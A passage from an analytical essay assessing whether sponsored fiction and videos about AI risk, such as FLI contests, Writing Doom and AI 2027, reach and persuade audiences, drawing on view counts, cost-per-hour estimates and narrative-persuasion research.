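Several contests gave top prizes to people who needed no persuading. Richard Ngo, who won AI Fables, was already an AI researcher. Wagner won a second prize in the EA Forum's 2021 contest and shared another with his team in the 2022 worldbuilding contest. The *Core Central* team also won a second prize in 2022, and all seven members worked at Cambridge centers that study AI or threats to humanity. The Future of Life Institute lists five at CSER and three at the Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence, counting John Burden at both. The *Hall of Mirrors* team included MIRI's former president Michael Vassar and Matija Franklin, a doctoral student working on AI ethics and alignment. Their teammate Bryce Hidysmith had worked in fashion design and fortune-telling before moving into finance and policy research.

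Mako Yass, who took first place, is harder to classify. According to the Future of Life Institute, he has a background in programming and analytic philosophy and calls himself a "stray philosopher-designer". He had no job in the field, but he joined discussions on the EA Forum and posted a long appendix there about the risks his entry had left out.

The judges' taste also closely matched that of at least one effective altruist. Before the results came out, Wagner's post *Here are the finalists from FLI’s $100K Worldbuilding Contest* recommended three worlds besides the one Wagner had helped to build, and briefly praised two more. Each of the five won one of the eight top prizes. If Wagner had picked five of the other 19 finalists at random, the chance of all five winning would have been about 1 in 550. Wagner may simply have recognized good work, and the post also encouraged readers to send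 the institute feedback during the judging. Still, entrants whose idea of a good future appealed less to effective altruists may have been at a disadvantage.

Some prizes went to outsiders. A Kenyan team made *Digital Nations*, and two University of Bristol academics helped create *Crossing Points*. The Future of Life Institute described one of the three creators of *Computing Counsel* as a machine learning expert with a chemical engineering degree who wrote as a hobby. A team from the Millennium Project, which researches the future in general, was among the fourth-place winners.

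The Future of Life Institute's 2024 contest on superintelligence rewarded a very different group. Fourteen people in six countries made the six winning entries, and the roles the institute lists for them include filmmaker, account manager, illustrator and prop artist. The only AI researcher it names is Yoshua Bengio, whom one of the winners interviewed. The grand prize winner, Suzy Shepherd, did have some connection to the movement. She had made an advertisement for Giving What We Can, an effective altruist group that asks people to pledge part of their income to charity, though she could have done so without agreeing with the group about AI.

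The two briefs probably explain much of this difference. In 2022 entrants had to explain how the world kept AGI under control, which is much easier for someone who has already spent years on the question. In 2024 they had to make a difficult idea clear to an audience of their choice, which gave professional communicators the advantage. A sponsor can therefore make winners from outside the field much more likely by choosing a task that suits them.

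### Studying a subject in order to enter

Entrants far outnumbered winners, and they had to think about AI whether or not anyone saw the result. The Future of Life Institute reports that the 352 people who completed the 2022 worldbuilding contest came from 44 countries. Many others started but gave up. The Millennium Project's *Millennium Project Team takes 4th Place in the 2045 WORLD BUILD CONTEST* (2022) reports about 500 registrations, more than three times the number of finished entries.

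The number of countries is weak evidence that a contest reached new people, because effective altruism and LessWrong have followers in many countries. Wagner's complaint about the other entries is better evidence. Many of their creators didn't seem to realize alignment was difficult, which people who had followed the subject for years would have known. But the complaint is also evidence against the idea that entering a contest teaches people about AI risk.

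Studying may also do little for people who already know the subject. Vassar told the Future of Life Institute that the project was fun and made some of his ideas more concrete, but that his basic view of where the world was going had stayed about the same since GPT-3, a language model released in 2020. Tracy Kamande of the *Digital Nations* team was more enthusiastic. She thought that trying to imagine realistic futures while taking new technology seriously helps people learn more and live more deliberately.

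The people most likely to learn something new were probably professionals who entered in 2024 with little background in AI. A six-person American team made magazine covers from the future and had to find sources for the dangers each cover showed. Seven game developers in the Philippines built *Ctrl+Cmd*, in which players run an AI company, so the developers had to decide how each kind of research would affect society. One judge thought they got some of these effects wrong, but they had spent far longer thinking about them than a viewer spends on a film.

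The institute also tried to get television writers to do this kind of work. Hollywood, Health and Society partnered with it and the Writers Guild of America East to run a contest for the pilot episode of a series set in a plausible, hopeful future. Jones (2022), in *FLI June 2022 Newsletter*, described this as a follow-up to the worldbuilding contest. Television writers who entered could use what they learned in later scripts, even if they didn't win. However, the contest's examples of a good future were environmental sustainability, fairness and peace, so a writer could enter without learning much about AI.

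The institute budgeted at most $140,000 in 2022, or no more than about $400 for each person who finished. Prizes came to a little under $400 per entry in 2024 and roughly $330 in 2025. If that sum gets an outsider to spend several days learning about AI, the contest may be a reasonable way to teach people about the subject, even if nobody reads their entries. But no sponsor seems to have asked entrants what they believed before and after the contest, which would have cost almost nothing.

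Entrants whom a contest led into AI safety are also hard to find. By 2023, Wagner spent most of the time available for effective altruism on Rational Animations, but had belonged to the movement before entering either contest. One runner-up in AI Fables approached the same studio about turning a set of comic scripts into videos. Dr Waku's interview with Bengio probably wouldn't have happened without the competition. The interview gave the public a video, but it can't have made Bengio worry about AI, because he had already been warning people about it for more than a year.

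### Dozens of plays and half a million views

For the 2021 and 2023 writing contests, the main public figures on readership are scores on the EA Forum and LessWrong, where most readers already accept the stories' concerns. The worldbuilding contest was supposed to reach a wider audience, since the Future of Life Institute promoted the winning worlds through a podcast. On Zencastr, a podcast host, the episode about *Core Central* had 64 plays about nine months after release. The episode about *To Light* had 78 after about two years, and the one about *Computing Counsel* had 284 after a year or more.

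These counts probably leave out most of the audience, because people could also listen through Apple, Spotify and YouTube. They are more useful for comparison with the institute's ordinary interviews on the same host. When the *Core Central* episode had 64 plays, seven interviews from the following months had between 99 and 244. People who already followed the podcast were therefore less interested in the imagined worlds than in its usual guests. If each of the 352 entrants worked for 20 hours, which is a guess, they spent about 7,000 hours on the contest. Eight episodes with 284 plays each, at an hour per play, would add about 2,300 hours. On this host, the contest's largest audience may have been the people who entered it.

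Shepherd's *Writing Doom* did far better. By September 2025, less than a year after the institute announced its prize, the 27-minute film had about 507,000 views. If the average viewer watched a third of it, people had spent about 76,000 hours watching the film. That is 26 cents an hour if we use the $20,000 prize as the cost. Shepherd's actual cost may have been higher if we include her own time.

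80,000 Hours is a useful comparison because it published its costs and watch time. In 2025 it started a YouTube channel called AI in Context. The first long video retold the scenario *AI 2027*, and the second covered Elon Musk's chatbot Grok calling itself "MechaHitler". Neither is fiction, but 80,000 Hours looks for stories it can attach technical points to, and it thinks the storytelling kept people watching.

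| Film or video | Views | Hours watched | Cost counted | Cost per hour |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Writing Doom* | 507,000 (September 2025) | About 76,000 (estimated) | $20,000 prize | $0.26 |
| 80,000 Hours on *AI 2027* | 8.9 million (December 2025) | 1.4 million | About $160,000 | $0.11 |
| 80,000 Hours on Grok | 2.7 million (December 2025) | 419,000 | About $174,000 | About $0.40 |

*Writing Doom* compares well. It cost less per hour watched than one of the two professional videos, and it had neither an established channel nor a newsletter with 500,000 subscribers to launch it. But it is the most successful entry from one contest, and the comparison leaves out the other $50,000 in prizes and the cost of running the competition. If nobody had watched any other entry, the full $70,000 in prizes would come to about 92 cents for each of the film's 76,000 hours watched.

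### How much is a minute worth?

Donors who fund both films and explanatory videos need a way to compare them. In *How cost-effective are AI safety YouTubers?*, Marcus Abramovitch and Austin Chen (2025) proposed the "quality-adjusted viewer-minute" and asked how many each channel produced per dollar. Chen wanted to know because Manifund, where he works, had raised money for such videos and was thinking of supporting more.

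Their calculation starts with the total number of minutes people watched, then multiplies it by three weights:

- **Audience** is 1 for a person picked at random from the whole world, and higher for someone with more influence or talent. Most audiences score between 1 and 10.
- **Fidelity** measures how well a minute gets an important idea across. An average minute of Robert Miles's videos scores 1.
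- **Alignment of message** runs from 1, for exactly what the donor wants people to hear, down to –1 for the opposite.

Suppose a ten-minute video costs $10,000 and gets 300,000 views, and the average viewer watches a third of it. People have then watched a million minutes. With an audience weight of 4, a fidelity of 0.5 and a message the donor fully supports, that becomes two million adjusted minutes, or 200 per dollar. Abramovitch and Chen found that good channels produced 150 to 300 per dollar. They estimated that a Super Bowl advertisement would produce about 24, not counting the cost of making it.

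The weights can easily decide the result. *Writing Doom* would score about 456 per dollar with the weights in this example, but only 68 with an audience weight of 1 and a fidelity of 0.3. The first score is well above those of the good channels and the second is well below, and nobody has measured anything that would help a donor choose between the two scores.

Abramovitch gave Miles's audience a weight of 12, three times that of Rational Animations. He had asked roughly 50 people which AI safety YouTubers they watched, and all of them mentioned Miles first. But he met most of them at two San Francisco gathering places popular with people in AI safety. Michaël Trazzi, who also makes AI safety videos, objected that Miles was simply the first well-known YouTuber on the subject. The survey was a good way to find out whom insiders watch, but it provided very little evidence about which videos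 reach anyone else.

The underlying figures were also uncertain. Miles replied that his funding was less than a third of the estimate, and that the total left out his popular appearances on another channel, Computerphile. He estimated that the analysis had understated his cost-effectiveness by a factor of at least 12. Part of the gap arose because Abramovitch had deliberately counted unpaid time as a cost. Rational Animations had the most views of any channel on the list but ranked eighth because it had spent so much. The studio confirmed that its grants totaled about $4.4 million, including $2.78 million from Open Philanthropy.

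Another commenter ranked the channels by views per dollar instead of minutes per dollar, which moved Trazzi's TikTok clips to first place. This commenter thought a person's first minute with the subject probably matters far more than the hundredth. Abramovitch answered that nobody changes career because of a one-minute clip. Advertisers seem to agree with him, since Drew Spartz, who runs the channel AI Species, reported that they pay 10 to 100 times less per view for short videos than for long ones.

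### Viewers who agreed already

None of the three weights measures whether viewers already agreed. A donor who gives a high audience weight to future researchers may favor channels whose viewers already know about AI risk. One commenter suggested giving less credit for a channel's existing subscribers and more for views above its usual number. Abramovitch was reluctant because he thought people often need one to three years of contact with effective altruist ideas before they make a major career change. On that view, another video for someone who half agrees is still useful. This is a reasonable defense of films meant to recruit, but it doesn't help a sponsor who promised to reach new audiences.

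The 80,000 Hours video about *AI 2027* probably reached many people new to 80,000 Hours. The channel was new, and its makers had hoped for 50,000 views at most. Only 4% of the traffic came from outside YouTube. Many of the first viewers came from the newsletter, and the share of people who clicked on the video rose as YouTube showed it more widely. Some viewers commented that language models merely predict text and could never become superintelligent, so not everyone watching agreed. But YouTube tends to recommend videos to people who have liked similar ones, so viewers new to 80,000 Hours may already have been worried about AI for years.

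Even an accurate count of new viewers would not measure what they did next. In May 2025 a small YouTube channel, Siliconversations, released a video urging people to email their political representatives about AI. The video had about 80,000 views and led to more than 2,000 emails, or about one for every 40 views. Rational Animations' video with ControlAI had about 1.4 million views, roughly 17 times as many, but apparently led to fewer emails. Trazzi thought this was because the smaller channel had made the request the whole point of its video.

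80,000 Hours admitted that it had no good data on who was watching the videos or whether they changed anyone's behavior. Its guesses about the value of an hour of viewing ranged from 1/3 to 1/300 of an hour spent reading its website. At the low end, the *AI 2027* video's 1.4 million hours of viewing would be worth fewer than 5,000 hours of reading.

### *AI 2027*

*AI 2027* is the strongest evidence that donors can fund a story that reaches a wide audience. It came out in April 2025 and has two endings, one in which the race to superintelligence continues and one in which it slows down. The group behind it, the AI Futures Project, is a nonprofit that depends on donations. Its director, Daniel Kokotajlo, had complained in 2022, commenting as kokotajlod, that the worldbuilding contest let writers play on "easy mode". In *AI 2027*, he and his colleagues tried to describe what they thought would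 happen.

*AI 2027* was not written to a sponsor's brief. It grew out of a 2021 blog post in which Kokotajlo predicted the next five years of AI, year by year. According to Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027*, the post was so accurate that OpenAI hired him a year later, and he began the sequel after breaking with the company in 2024. When the AI Futures Project (2025) sought funding on Manifund, it told donors they would be betting on the team rather than on any particular activity. By September 2025 it had received $1.44 million from the Survival and Flourishing Fund, which supports work on threats to humanity, and $3.05 million from private donors.

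Those grants came after the scenario became famous, so they can't have caused its success. They are closer to the approach cautious funders prefer, which is to wait until a story has readers before spending heavily on it. *AI 2027* is therefore good evidence that people will read a donor-supported story, but we can't learn much from it about whether a sponsor can commission a popular one.

The website had about a million unique visitors within months. The *New York Times* covered it, and the policy writer Dean Ball, whose views differ from the authors', responded positively. Vice President JD Vance also read it, according to Axios' *First look* (2026). Some readers wrote their own scenarios, as the AI Futures Project had hoped, including one in which AGI takes longer to arrive. Vance is not a typical member of the rationalist community, and no contest story is known to have reached anyone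 as powerful.

Most attempts to measure an audience stop making sense when one of the readers is the vice president. Abramovitch and Chen suggested that an audience of only the US president might deserve a weight of a billion. If the vice president had a tenth of that weight and read for half an hour, he would account for three billion adjusted minutes, over 300 times the total for all viewers of *Writing Doom* under the more generous weights. Whether those minutes were worth anything depends on what he did because of them, and there is no public evidence that the scenario changed any of his decisions.

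The authors also had advantages that funding can't easily provide. Kokotajlo had a record of successful predictions and had left OpenAI in a dispute that made the news. His coauthor Eli Lifland ranked first in a forecasting competition run by the research organization RAND, and Scott Alexander, who helped with the writing, already had a large following. An equally good story by a less prominent team might have reached far fewer readers.

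The AI Futures Project's *About Us* page directs interested readers to a course on AI governance, policy fellowships and MATS, but the project hasn't published how many people followed those links. The only career changes it has reported came from a separate four-hour exercise it runs, in which 8 to 14 people play the US president, the head of an AI company and other roles as AGI arrives. Two players said the exercise had caused them to change their career path.

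By then the project had run about 35 of these exercises, for 280 to 490 players if nobody played twice. The two reported career changes work out to roughly one for every 140 to 245 players, a far higher rate than one would expect among readers of a website. But the players were a select group, many of whom probably already worked on AI or policy, and neither of the two who changed careers is known to have gone into research. Even so, the players had spent an afternoon making decisions inside the story, which is closer to entering a contest than to reading.

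## Does a story written to a brief persuade as well?

Some people who prefer fiction written without a sponsor suspect that readers can tell when a story was commissioned. In their view, the writer bends the plot toward the message, and readers notice and argue back as they would with an advertisement. But most stories without a sponsor also fail, because they aren't very good. If sponsored stories fail for the same reason, a sponsor can fix the problem by finding better writers.

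Nobody seems to have directly compared commissioned and uncommissioned stories about AI risk. The best evidence comes from psychology experiments and from dramas about health, prejudice and family life.

### Getting lost in a story

Psychologists use the term "narrative transportation" for absorption in a story. An absorbed reader pictures the scenes, feels for the characters and stops noticing the room. Green and Brock (2000), in *The Role of Transportation in the Persuasiveness of Public Narratives*, proposed that such a reader also stops checking the story against what they know, and so adopts beliefs that fit it. They measured absorption by asking students to rate, on a seven-point scale, 15 statements about, for example, whether their minds had wandered and whether they could picture themselves in the scene.

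Three of their four experiments used *Murder at the Mall*, a nine-page excerpt adapted from a bestseller about how people die. In the story, a psychiatric patient stabs a little girl to death in a shopping mall. The text never states that malls are dangerous or that the world is unjust, but across the three experiments, students who were more absorbed in it were more likely to believe both. They also favored tighter supervision of psychiatric patients.

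In the second experiment, 69 students reread the story and circled anything that seemed false. The more absorbed half circled 4.1 passages on average, compared with 10.5 for the less absorbed half. This fits the idea that absorption makes readers less inclined to argue back.

Green and Brock checked whether people who already think malls are dangerous get more absorbed in a story about a murder in one. Among 50 students who had given their opinions weeks earlier, those opinions didn't predict absorption. In the last experiment, the researchers changed absorption directly. Students read a three-page story about a starving boy and his dog, stranded on the ice, who refuse to harm each other. Some read it normally, while others looked for words too difficult for a fourth-grader. The word hunters were less absorbed, scoring 59 against 64. On a seven-point scale of agreement with beliefs about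 loyalty and friendship, people who hadn't read the story averaged 4.50, the word hunters 4.65 and the normal readers 4.86, so the distraction removed more than half of the story's effect.

A reader who keeps noticing a sponsor's message may be in much the same position as the word hunters, but the researchers didn't test that. They told some students that the story was fact and others that it was fiction. The label didn't affect absorption and had no consistent effect on beliefs, but neither label indicated that somebody wanted to change readers' minds.

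The quality of the story mattered more. *Murder at the Mall* and a classic short story scored between 70 and 75 for absorption, while four less celebrated stories scored between 59 and 64. One of those four, *The Kidnapping*, came from an earlier psychology experiment and scored 60, about the same as a detective story from a popular mystery magazine. This is only one example, but it suggests that fiction produced for a purpose can absorb readers as much as ordinary professional work, though much less than the best. The plot also affected absorption, which fell from 74 to 62 when the researchers replaced the murder in *Murder at the Mall* with a clown blowing bubbles and kept much of the rest.

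People who enjoy hard thinking were about as likely as anyone else to become absorbed, and they didn't find more false notes. This is encouraging for anyone who gives novels to olympiad contestants, but HPMOR's admirers value it for teaching readers to test claims, and absorption seems to work by suspending that habit. Green and Appel (2024) still list reduced resistance to persuasion among the likely results of transportation. A field that needs researchers who will question its arguments shouldn't want them to join because of a story alone. HPMOR's readers could at least move on to Yudkowsky's essays, which gave them arguments to dispute.

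### Does a lesson spoil a drama?

*The persuasive effects of narrative entertainment* (Rahmani, Montano and colleagues, 2025) is the largest study comparing purposeful and ordinary drama. It combines 77 comparisons from randomized experiments on films, television and radio, with 24,380 participants in all. In 63 of those comparisons, the control group got nothing or something unrelated instead of a drama.

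On average, a drama moved people toward its message by 0.236 standard deviations, which means that about 59% of the people who had seen it would agree with the message more than the median person who hadn't. This is a modest change, but a sponsor could reasonably be pleased with it. *Meta-analytic evidence for the persuasive effect of narratives* (Braddock and Dillard, 2016), an earlier review, found correlations of 0.17 for beliefs and 0.19 for attitudes, which work out to somewhat larger effects of 0.35 to 0.39 standard deviations.

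Rahmani and colleagues then compared dramas designed or commissioned to change people with dramas made mainly to entertain. The first group included a sitcom intended to reduce prejudice against Arabs and Muslims, and the second included *The Hunger Games*. The two groups had almost identical average effects.

| Dramas and experiments | Average effect (standard deviations) | Viewers above the level that half of non-viewers exceed |
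|---|---|---|
| Made to change people | 0.233 | 59% |
| Made to entertain | 0.241 | 60% |
| Tested in a laboratory | 0.322 | 63% |
| Tested in the field | 0.112 | 54% |
| Measured immediately | 0.268 | 61% |
| Measured more than a day later | 0.199 | 58% |

This is good evidence that a lesson doesn't necessarily make a drama less persuasive, but the two kinds of drama were tested under different conditions. Researchers were much more likely to test the purposeful dramas in the field, where effects tend to be smaller, and they tested the entertainment mainly on prejudice, where both kinds seem to do best. Both differences probably make the purposeful dramas look weaker than they are. On the other hand, the makers of the purposeful dramas chose a target in advance and built the drama around it, whereas researchers testing *The Hunger Games* had to work out afterward what it might have changed.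 Rahmani and colleagues don't think anyone can tell in advance which of these is the easier test, and they recommend randomly assigning people to one kind of drama or the other on the same subject.

The comparison also groups stories by purpose rather than by who paid for them. Yudkowsky wanted HPMOR to teach, so it might well belong with the purposeful dramas even though no funder ordered it. The result therefore counts against the idea that wanting to teach weakens a story, but it is much weaker evidence about the effects of a contest deadline, a sponsor who judges the entries, or a brief to promote a particular essay.

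How a writer delivers the message may still matter. In *Human-AI Narrative Synthesis to Foster Shared Understanding in Civic Decision-Making* (2025), people read AI-written stories based on the views of others in a public debate. Readers of stories made up mostly of experiences reported more respect for and trust in people who disagreed with them than did readers of stories made up mostly of opinions. Respecting people is different from agreeing with them, but the finding supports the AI Fables brief's instruction not to moralize.

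Contest stories have to get people to start reading, and none of these experiments tested that. Participants usually watched or listened because a researcher had arranged it. Rahmani and colleagues also looked at 14 direct comparisons between stories and plain messages with the same information. The stories did better by 0.231 standard deviations, but the range of plausible values ran from –0.133 to 0.595, so the true advantage could be zero. They suggest that the main benefit of a story may be that it attracts people who would never sit through a lecture. A commissioned story that nobody chooses to read lacks that benefit, and its sponsor might have done as well with an essay.

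### Television in Nigeria and Brazil

Commissioned drama can change behavior as well as survey answers. Banerjee, La Ferrara and Orozco Olvera (2019) tested *MTV Shuga*, a television series about young people and HIV, in a randomized trial with more than 5,000 young adults in urban Nigeria. Eight months later, *Shuga* viewers were twice as likely to have been tested for HIV as those who had watched an unrelated series, and the women among them had fewer sexually transmitted infections. The effects were stronger in viewers who were more involved in the story, as the transportation research would predict.

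How many more people a doubling represents depends on the starting rate. If 3 in 100 people would have taken a test anyway, doubling the rate means 3 more in every 100. Even so, these are real tests and infections, and the sponsors set out to influence them.

Brazilian soap operas seem to have lowered the country's birth rate without anyone intending it. Globo, the dominant television network, filled its evening soap operas with small families. La Ferrara, Chong and Duryea (2008), in *Soap Operas and Fertility*, studied 115 of these serials, broadcast between 1965 and 1999, and found that 72% of the main female characters aged 50 or under had no children and another 21% had one. Brazil's fertility rate fell from about six children per woman in 1960 to 2.3 in 2000, although the government never had a policy of limiting births and for a time banned advertisements for contraceptives.

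Globo's signal reached different parts of the country in different years, so the economists could compare areas that had it with areas that didn't yet. Women in areas with the signal were 0.6 percentage points less likely to give birth in a given year, a fall of about 6% from the average. Two extra years of schooling had about the same effect. Births fell by 8% among women aged 25 to 34 and 11% among those aged 35 to 44, with no clear change among teenagers and women in their early twenties. Women were apparently stopping having children earlier rather than starting later.

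This was not a randomized trial, but the economists found no sign that Globo had expanded first into places where families were already shrinking. Politicians had handed out broadcasting licenses largely as favors, and earlier changes in the birth rate didn't predict where the signal went next. Parents in areas with Globo were also more likely to name their children after that year's characters, which suggests that they were following the serials and didn't just own a television. La Ferrara and colleagues reached the same conclusions in the version they published in 2012.

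Births and HIV tests are too different to compare, so it isn't clear that the entertainers did better than the health campaigners. It is more useful for a sponsor to know that in both cases viewers spent many hours with characters who had lives like theirs and faced the same choices. The resemblance may have been important in Brazil, where a rival network that relied on imported Mexican and American programs had no significant effect on births.

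Money also helped. An average episode of a Globo serial cost about $125,000, roughly 15 times what the leading Mexican producer spent and more than the top prize in any of the AI contests.

### Experiments with AI scenarios

Very few experiments have tested whether stories about AI change readers' beliefs, and those that come closest used short scenarios, talks or articles instead of fiction with characters.

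In March 2024 Anil Menon, a professor at UC Merced, and a colleague surveyed Americans about automation. Three randomly chosen groups read a short passage in which experts predicted that AI could replace workers from software engineers to nurses. The passage gave the date as 2026, 2030 or 2060, and a fourth group saw no date. People who read that the change was imminent weren't significantly more alarmed than people who read that it was decades away. Menon called their beliefs "stubborn". The passage was about jobs rather than losing control of AI. It also had no plot or characters, so the result may show only that a date by itself doesn't frighten people.

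The LessWrong post *conflict scenarios may increase cooperation estimates* describes a pilot with 42 members of a LessWrong chat group. About half read about an imaginary national crisis caused by AI before estimating how likely the United States and China were to cooperate. As the title suggests, reading the scenario may have raised their estimates. But each group had only about 21 people, all recruited from a community that already discusses AI risk, so the result does little more than justify a larger study.

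The biggest change came from a talk and two-sided conversation at Harvard. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) reports that attendees' median estimate of the chance that advanced AI, developed unimpeded, would cause an existential catastrophe rose from 50% to 70%. People who already knew the subject well moved less, which supports the case for seeking out newcomers. But the median attendee already put the chance at 50% before the event, so the audience was hardly a cross-section of the public. They had also chosen to attend, and they answered the second survey while the arguments were still fresh.

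A climate experiment suggests some caution about emotional stories. *AI-Generated Letters from the Future* (2026) tested personalized, AI-written letters from the future on American parents. The letters could make parents more emotionally engaged without leading them to do more about the climate. Each parent saw only two scenarios in a single session, and the researchers thought repeated contact might work better.

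A sponsor could build a proper test mostly from existing research methods. In *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025), AI experts read one of four randomly assigned passages, including a vivid near-future scenario and a neutral news article for comparison. In *Does Anthropomorphic Language Impact Public Perceptions of AI?* (2026), people answered a survey before and after reading a packet of articles, one version of which covered only severe dangers. A sponsor could replace the articles with a prize-winning story, a story on the same theme that was not written to a brief, and an unrelated story. Telling only half of the readers about the sponsor would separate the effect of the writing from the effect of knowing who paid for it.

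### From an opinion to a career

Even a clear success in such a test would not show that fiction can recruit researchers. A viewer can decide alone to get an HIV test, which takes an afternoon, whereas becoming an alignment researcher can take years of study and depends on someone else offering a place or a job.

Small average changes in opinion can still matter at the extremes. Suppose that 1 person in 10,000 would take up AI safety research without reading a story, that people do so once their concern passes some very high level, and that concern follows a bell curve. If a story raises everyone's concern by 0.236 standard deviations, about 2.5 people in 10,000 would pass that level, more than doubling recruitment. But this calculation makes three unlikely assumptions: that the story moves the most concerned people as much as everyone else, that the effect lasts for years, and that concern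 is all a person needs.

The evidence on how long the effect lasts is mixed. Effects measured from a week to two years after a drama were not significantly smaller on average than those measured immediately, but this comparison is between different studies of different dramas. When researchers have followed the same people over time, they have nearly always seen the effect shrink.

Dramas also tend to change opinions about the particular issue they portray. Rahmani and colleagues know of few experiments in which a story changed people's values more broadly, as HPMOR's admirers believe it does. Someone choosing between AI safety and a job in finance has to decide how important the issue is. Only four of the studies they combined measured whether a drama made people consider an issue more important, and the average effect, 0.163, could easily have been zero. Most researchers haven't tested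 whether stories produce the kind of change that recruitment requires.

*The differential impact of statistical and narrative evidence*, a review of earlier experiments, offers slight support for fiction. It found that statistics had more effect on beliefs and attitudes, while stories had more effect on what people intended to do. A sponsor might therefore use nonfiction to convince people that AI is dangerous and a story to get them to act on it.

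### A novel, a fable and a short film

The commissioned works that people compare with HPMOR differ from it in more than their funding.

| | Serial novel (HPMOR) | Fable of up to 6,000 words | Short film (*Writing Doom*) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time needed | About 44 hours | Up to 24 minutes | 27 minutes |
| Time with the characters | Weeks, or five years for readers who followed the serial | One sitting | One sitting |
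| What the reader or viewer can do next | Read the next chapter, then the author's essays | Look for other posts by the author | Watch another video or look up the subject |

A short story can absorb people. Green and Brock's students were more absorbed in nine pages of *Murder at the Mall* than in either of two 20-page stories. But a fable can't bring readers back the next week to find out what happened to a character they care about, as HPMOR and the Brazilian serials did. It also doesn't give them time between chapters to try out an idea or discuss it with a friend.

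Film may have an advantage over print. *Impact of narratives on persuasion in health communication*, which combined 25 studies, found that stories on audio and video had significant effects but printed ones did not. But the overall effect was very small, with a correlation of 0.063, and Green and Brock's printed stories did change beliefs. If the finding carries over to AI, the film of *The King and the Golem* may persuade more people than the text, even though the words are nearly the same.

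Length and repeated contact depend on the format, and a sponsor can pay for both. *MTV Shuga*, for example, was a commissioned series. Contests push writers toward short pieces because judges have to read every entry, but a grant could support a serial for a year. A story in any format, commissioned or not, can also give the audience something to do next. A sponsor can end it with a link to a good introduction or a course, then count how many people follow the link.

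Commissioning has more effect on who decides a story's future. In a contest, a few judges choose the winner, usually once, and the writer has little reason to continue after the prize. Yudkowsky could see from the response to his first chapters that people wanted more, and he kept writing for five years. A sponsor could reproduce some of that process by paying several writers to start serials, publishing the opening chapters where readers have no special interest in AI, and paying for more of the serials that readers return to.
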